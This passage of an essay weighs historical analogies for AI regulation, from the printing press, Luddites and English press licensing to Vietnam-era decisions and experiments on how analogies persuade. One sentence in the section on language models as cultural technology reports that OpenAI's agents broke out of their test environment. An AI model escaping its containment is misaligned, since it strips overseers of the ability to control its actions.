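The printing press is a poor example of misplaced alarm. De Strata was right that printing would make Ovid cheap and scribes poorer, though most people today don't mind cheap copies of Ovid. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* quotes a sixteenth-century vicar of Croydon who told his congregation, "We must root out printing or printing will root us out." His fear had some basis if LeCun, who admires the press, is right that it led to the rise of Protestantism and two centuries of religious conflict.

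Transformer makes a better case that resistance fails. Its main example is the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Up to a million people worked in textiles, but there were never more than a few thousand active Luddites, mostly skilled men whose trade was at risk. Far more people stood to gain from cheap cloth. The essay acknowledges that the Luddites had real grievances, since wages lagged behind profits for decades. It predicts that the backlash against AI will be just as noisy and will also fail, because most people will welcome lower legal fees even if young lawyers suffer.

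One reader of the essay replied that AI is different because it replaces thinking. A scribe who lost work to the press could still use his mind, and a displaced weaver could still work in a factory, but AI takes over analysis and writing, the skills that the best-paid jobs depend on. How much this difference weakens the analogy depends on the general claim the analogy is meant to support.

| Claim that the press and the looms are meant to support | Effect of the difference |
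|---|---|
| Some technologies that people feared turned out well | None. Printing did, whatever AI does |
| Displaced workers usually find other work in the end | Serious. Ottoman calligraphers found work at the new presses, but AI might do the new jobs as well |
| Worries about what a new medium does to the mind are usually exaggerated | Moderate. The owner of a printed book still has to read it, while a student can hand in an AI's essay without thinking |
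| Workers who resist a useful technology usually fail to stop it | Indirect. It depends on how many people lose, and how powerful they are |

The distinction in the last row, whether a machine replaces muscle or mind, does not in itself affect whether opponents can stop it. But if the essay is right that the Luddites failed because winners far outnumbered losers, a technology that threatens most office workers could meet much stronger resistance. Those workers also have more political influence than weavers did. The essay acknowledges this and even suggests that the more labour a technology saves, the more likely it is to face serious barriers, which is hard to reconcile with its headline.

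The list also suffers from survivorship bias, because a technology that opponents managed to stop is unlikely to appear on it.

The two popular uses of the press are also in some tension. If the Ottomans kept it out for 200 years, resistance is not always futile. Someone can hold both views by saying that one country can block a technology at home, and be worse off for it, but cannot stop the rest of the world from adopting it. LeCun seems to believe something like this. On that view, however, de Strata's failure in Venice is no reason to think that a government would fail to restrict AI within its own borders.

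### The lesson of the English licensers

Restrictions that certainly existed are a better guide to regulation than one that may never have existed. The English Crown found that punishing people after publication, even by burning them at the stake, was not enough to control the quantity of print. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how this led authorities to censor works before publication. The Star Chamber, a royal court, issued rules for the press.

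The Crown also needed someone to enforce its rules, so in 1557 it chartered the Stationers' Company, the guild of London printers and booksellers. The charter gave members a near-monopoly on printing and the power to search for illegal presses. Those presses were usually competitors, so the guild had a commercial reason to search thoroughly. Censorship and monopoly supported each other until the licensing law lapsed in 1695. The copyright act of 1710 then gave rights to authors as well as to the trade.

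*Understanding technology regulation through history* (Cinar, 2025) studies the regulation of the press in early modern England for lessons about new technologies. McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI* (2025) summarises two of these lessons. People needed both money and a direct connection to the technology to influence the rules, and preventing monopoly and censorship depended on involving a broad range of people.

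The first finding seems to carry over to AI fairly well. The Crown wanted to suppress heresy and sedition, whereas a modern government might want to prevent cyberattacks, but this difference hardly affects who shapes the rules. In both cases officials depend on an industry for knowledge, and the largest firms have the most to spend on persuading them. A stronger objection is that governments now make rules differently. Today's regulators answer to elected politicians, courts and a free press, which may give outsiders a hearing they did not get from the Star Chamber.

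Whether AI rules would lead to censorship depends largely on what they cover. A regulator who checks whether a model helps people make nerve gas doesn't need to examine the political content of its answers, whereas the English licensers examined opinions because they wanted to control them. Still, a regulator who can refuse to license a model that millions of people consult has a power that a later government could abuse. LeCun's main fear is that a few companies will control what everyone reads, and England's licensed monopoly is much better evidence for that danger than the sultans' restrictions on printing.

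England also counts against the claim that restricting the press leads to decline, because it restricted printing for well over a century and later became the first country to industrialise. LeCun could correctly reply that licensing is much milder than a ban, but most proposals for regulating AI are also closer to licensing.

Cinar's findings come from one country, so they can't establish that broad participation usually prevents monopoly, but they do identify a mechanism that people can look for in other countries.

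### Is a language model a kind of printing press?

Some researchers think the printing press and large AI models are the same kind of technology. In 2025 the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argued in *Science* that people should think of large AI models as a cultural and social technology, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, rather than mainly as intelligent agents. They reasoned that the models let people draw on information that others have accumulated.

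On this view, the reader's objection that AI replaces thinking misdescribes AI. A model that drafts a contract draws on thousands of contracts that lawyers wrote, somewhat as a printed handbook does. But this does not support the claim that displaced workers will find other jobs. If a law firm no longer needs a junior lawyer, the fact that the model learned from people's work gives the firm no reason to hire one.

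The view is most helpful for questions that print also raised, such as who should be paid for copied work and who decides what the public can find. It helps less with AI agents because, unlike a press, they can act without someone operating them. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke out of their test environment. Farrell and colleagues could fairly answer that markets and bureaucracies also have effects that nobody intended, and that societies have learned to restrain them.

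The difference matters most to anyone who expects society to adapt to AI as it adapted to print. William Caxton set up England's first press in 1476, and Parliament passed the copyright act 234 years later. Society could tolerate a slow response when each harmful book needed a printer, paper and a cart, but a slow response would be much riskier with software that can copy itself and act within minutes.

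## Do decision-makers change their minds when shown the differences?

In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich gave 42 political science students an invented crisis in which a large dictatorship threatened a small democracy, and asked them what the United States should do. In one version, the invasion was called a "blitzkrieg", refugees fled in railway boxcars and officials met in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, the invasion was called a "quickstrike", refugees fled in small boats and officials met in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War. Students whose version contained reminders of the Second World War recommended a more forceful response.

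Gilovich's paper, *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), also reports the same kind of mistake among people who judge players for a living. In its experiments, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches gave higher ratings to invented players when the descriptions included irrelevant comparisons with current professionals.

The name of a meeting room has no effect on whether an intervention succeeds, so it should not have affected the students' advice. But nobody had told the students that the crisis was like the Second World War, so there was no stated analogy for a critic to rebut. The experiment also divided only 42 students among the versions, too few to estimate the size of the effect well.

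### When a president cites history

Later experiments have tested comparisons that a speaker makes openly. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) ran three experiments on a total of 4,444 Americans. Participants read about an invented crisis set in 2030 and a president's response to it. Some also read a historical comparison that the president used to justify the response.

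In one scenario, China invades Taiwan and the president proposes a strong military response, citing the 1938 Munich Agreement, in which Britain and France let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia. In another, China builds a military base in Panama and the president orders a naval blockade, citing the Cuban missile crisis. On average, the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher when the president made a historical comparison.

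Two comparisons had no clear effect. In a crisis over Iran's nuclear programme, the president cited either the Vietnam War or the Philippine–American War to explain why overthrowing the Iranian government would be a mistake, and ordered a limited strike instead. Blair and colleagues think these precedents failed because the president used them to argue against an option he had rejected, and they did not directly support the one he chose. If so, people do pay some attention to what a precedent is supposed to prove.

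The third experiment compared the Munich analogy with other justifications for the same policy. The analogy was more persuasive than the president's gut feeling, but about as persuasive as advice from government experts. Historical analogies may therefore have no special power to persuade, and a president may do better by giving almost any sensible reason than by giving none.

Citing history also improved people's opinion of the president's competence, intelligence and knowledge by 14.2 points, nearly twice the effect on their opinion of the policy. This could make the effect harder for a critic to undo. Showing that Taiwan differs from Czechoslovakia weakens the argument, but the president may still seem well informed.

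These experiments did not test that possibility, because no opponent replied to the president. They also studied members of the public rather than officials. Blair and colleagues cite research suggesting that such effects tend to recur among political elites, but officials who argue about a crisis for months and hear colleagues' objections are in a rather different position from someone reading a short description online.

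Earlier studies had found mostly weak effects or none. In Chile, for example, comparing police brutality with repression under the dictator Augusto Pinochet increased support for police reform only among people already inclined to favour it.

### George Ball's list

The best-known case of officials hearing the differences and going ahead anyway is the American decision to fight in Vietnam. In October 1964 George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, wrote a long memorandum against deeper involvement. Many of his colleagues thought of Vietnam as another Korea, where American troops had saved the South from a communist invasion. Ball listed the differences between the two wars, roughly as follows.

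| | South Korea, 1950 | South Vietnam, 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority for American action | A United Nations mandate | Requests from the South Vietnamese government |
| Allies | More than a dozen other countries sent troops | The United States was largely alone |
| Local government | Fairly stable | Weakened by repeated coups |
| Local people | Newly independent and ready to fight | Tired after some twenty years of war |
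| The attack | An army crossed the border | Fighters infiltrated slowly and joined a rebellion inside the country |

Whether these differences matter depends on which lesson someone drew from Korea. The last three are serious objections to the claim that American troops could save South Vietnam, because soldiers who can push an army back across a border may not be able to defeat a rebellion or hold a weak government together. The lack of a UN mandate matters more to the war's legitimacy than to whether the United States could win it.

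Korea was also a reason for caution, because China had entered that war when American forces approached its border and might do the same in Vietnam. None of the differences Ball identified weakens this warning, since China bordered North Vietnam too.

The memorandum reached President Lyndon Johnson early in 1965. He began sustained bombing of North Vietnam that March, and in July announced that he was raising American troop numbers in the South from 75,000 to 125,000.

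Ball thought a better precedent was the French war in Vietnam, which France had effectively lost at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. On 30 June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, answered with a memorandum on whether that analogy was useful. Bundy pointed out, among other things, that France had been fighting to keep colonial rule, while the United States was helping an independent country. This was true, but a foreign army could struggle against the same guerrillas whatever its reasons for being there.

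Both men knew how to list differences, and each listed them for the precedent he disliked. Barnett complains of the same double standard in debates about AI.

### Why the Korean analogy survived

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied these decisions in *Analogies at War* (1992), using government records and interviews with former officials. In Khong's account, analogies helped the officials define the situation, judge what was at stake and choose a response. Analogies also helped them judge how likely the response was to succeed, whether it was morally right and what its dangers were.

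Khong explains why the Korean analogy survived mainly through psychology. People tend to pick a precedent that comes easily to mind and looks similar on the surface. The Korean War was recent and had been fought in an Asian country divided between a communist North and a non-communist South. Once people have a precedent in mind, they interpret new information to fit it and discount what doesn't fit. An official who already saw Vietnam as another Korea could treat infiltration from the North as a slow invasion, and so count one of Ball's differences as a similarity.

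Personal experience probably mattered too. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* says that personal experience and vicarious memory are by far the most common sources of historical analogies. Dean Rusk, who was secretary of state in 1965, ran Far Eastern affairs at the State Department when the Korean War began. Ball had worked as a lawyer for the French government and watched France lose.

Some scholars doubt that analogies much influence decisions. They think leaders decide for other reasons, such as ideology or domestic politics, and then look for a precedent to justify the choice. Johnson, for instance, had good reason to fear that voters would blame him for losing South Vietnam, as many had blamed President Truman when China became communist.

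Khong replies that officials relied on Korea in private, where they had less need to justify themselves, as well as in public. He also argues that the analogy explains the form of the intervention. Officials inferred from Korea that the United States should resist, which ruled out withdrawal, but without provoking China, which ruled out the heaviest bombing.

This is better evidence than a count of how often officials mentioned Korea, but it isn't conclusive, because officials try to persuade each other in private too. Domestic politics could also have led to the same middle course, since Johnson wanted to avoid both a defeat and a large, visible war that would endanger his social programmes.

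The two explanations imply different advice for someone in Ball's position. If Khong is right, a critic has the best chance of changing officials' minds early, before they start reading every report through one precedent. If the sceptics are right, leaders will respond to even a perfect list of differences by looking for another justification, so a critic would do better to address their real worry. For Johnson, that might have meant showing how he could leave Vietnam without losing the next election.

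### May and Neustadt's remedy

Blair and colleagues report that the historian Ernest May found in 1973 that analogies tend to mislead policymakers because they take the first comparison that comes to mind and do not test whether it is relevant. May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt later taught officials a method for avoiding this, which they published in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Its first steps are:

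1. Sort what people believe about the present situation into what is known, what is unclear and what they merely presume.
2. For each precedent that comes to mind, list its likenesses to the present and its differences from it.
3. Only then consider what the precedent suggests doing.

One of their main examples is the swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a strain of flu that seemed related to the one that had killed more than half a million Americans in 1918. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and the government stopped the programme in December after some of the more than 40 million people vaccinated developed a rare form of paralysis.

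In early 1976, officials knew that the virus had spread among soldiers at the base, but not whether it would spread further or how deadly it would be. They presumed that a serious epidemic was likely enough to justify vaccinating everyone. A list of differences from 1918 would have included antibiotics, which doctors could now use against the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many flu patients.

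That difference makes 1918 a worse guide to how many people would die, but has no bearing on whether the virus would spread. To judge that, officials needed to look at the unclear column. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the committee that advised the government, had asked what evidence would justify vaccinating people immediately instead of stockpiling the vaccine. Neustadt and May generalized his question to ask what new facts would make someone change a presumption. This is probably the most useful part of the method, because people have to say in advance what would change their minds. Someone who cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent for AI could say, for example, that they would drop the analogy if a dangerous model no longer needed thousands of chips.

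There seems to be no controlled test of whether the method improves decisions. The Vietnam case isn't encouraging, since Ball did much of what the second step requires and lost the argument. But it isn't a fair test, because Ball wrote his list alone, as a known opponent of the war, whereas Neustadt and May wanted the decision-makers to write one before they argued about what to do.

The closest experiment may be *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007), in which Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight real but disguised conflicts. Experts using their unaided judgment were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Other experts listed as many similar cases as they could, rated how similar each was, and said which outcome it implied. The researchers used fixed rules to turn these answers into forecasts, which were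 right 46 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 60 per cent for experts who thought of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one.

This suggests that considering several precedents systematically can help, although experts who can think of two good cases may simply know more. The rules produced the forecasts, so the experiment doesn't show that the experts changed their own minds. The experts also rated overall similarity without explaining which differences mattered.

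### How people use analogies for new technologies

Ordinary people also use precedents when they discuss a new technology. The social scientist Claudia Schwarz-Plaschg studied the analogies people used in four public discussions of nanotechnology. *Nanotechnology is like* treats these analogies as rhetorical devices for accepting or rejecting particular products and for warning about what might happen. According to Nerlich (2017), Schwarz-Plaschg also found that people used analogies to close a debate. People who use a precedent this way are unlikely to welcome a list of differences between it and the new technology.

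Nanotechnology was often compared to asbestos and genetically modified crops. Schwarz-Plaschg (2018), in *The Power of Analogies for Imagining and Governing Emerging Technologies*, argues that analogies help people imagine what a technology might do, but also restrict what they imagine. Asbestos is an example of both. Some carbon nanotubes are long, thin fibres like those of asbestos, so the comparison drew attention to a plausible danger to the lungs. But it is a poor guide to nanoparticles that aren't fibres, and it doesn't help to decide who should own the patents.

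Schwarz-Plaschg's work shows what people try to do with analogies, but not how often they succeed. Matthijs Maas's 2023 review from the Institute for Law & AI, *AI is Like…*, collects 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, a weapon and the new electricity. Maas argues that such comparisons influence what engineers build, what researchers study, which problems reach the political agenda, which solutions governments consider and how courts apply the law.

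For example, the American military spent more than a decade describing the Internet as "cyberspace", another domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. Maas links this to a larger military role in computer security and to the creation of US Cyber Command. The comparison may have helped, but the armed forces also had an interest in a larger role and might have found another argument for it. The dispute over Khong's study involves the same problem, and a collection of cases can't solve it.

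Courts are a more promising place to look for decision-makers who changed their minds when shown the differences, because judges have to give reasons. Artists who sued the makers of image generators described the models as collage tools that store compressed copies of the artists' work. Critics answered that the models do not store such copies, and proposed comparing them to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. Whether the models store copies bears directly on the conclusion, because copyright law is largely about copying.

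Maas also mentions a 2011 experiment in which people read about crime in a city. Those who read that it was a "beast" were more likely to recommend tougher policing than those who read that it was a "virus", who put more emphasis on measures similar to public health ones. But most people in both groups favoured tougher policing. A metaphor can apparently shift opinion without changing the majority view.

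### What nobody has tested

No published experiment seems to have tested whether comparing AI with nuclear weapons changes support for regulating AI. Amodei compared selling chips to China with arming North Korea, and Huang called the comparison lunacy, but nobody appears to have measured whether either persuaded anyone.

Most research on attitudes to AI has addressed other questions. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments on 7,867 American adults, using messages about topics such as bias, fairness and the government's responsibilities. In separate interviews, the institute tried out metaphors that compared AI to an amplifier, a telescope and a rigged game. These metaphors explain how AI works or goes wrong, not what happened when governments regulated an earlier technology.

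*From tools to thieves* (2025) collected more than 12,000 responses in which Americans described AI through metaphors, including a fairy godmother and a wolf in sheep's clothing. People who already fear AI may choose more frightening metaphors, so these responses can't show that the metaphors caused the fear.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries that varied the features of proposed AI rules. It also found that people who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more. A nuclear comparison might therefore increase support by making AI seem more dangerous, but it could also make regulation seem hopeless to someone who thinks nuclear arms control failed.

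An experiment on differences would need at least four groups. All would read the same proposal, for example that an international agency should inspect AI data centres. The first group would read nothing else, and the second would also read that inspectors already check nuclear sites. The third would read this comparison with an irrelevant difference, such as that nuclear plants need cooling towers. The fourth would read the comparison with a relevant difference, such as that uranium gives off radiation and computer chips do not. If people judge differences well, support should fall in the fourth group but not in the third.

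Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose about half of people support the proposal and the comparison raises support by 7 percentage points, about the average effect Blair and colleagues found. By the usual formula, researchers would need roughly 800 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that effect. If the relevant difference removed only half of the effect, they would have to detect a gap of 3.5 points between the third and fourth groups. Halving the gap quadruples the number needed, to about 3,200 in each group, or 12,800 in all. That is nearly three times as many people as in the three experiments by Blair and colleagues combined.
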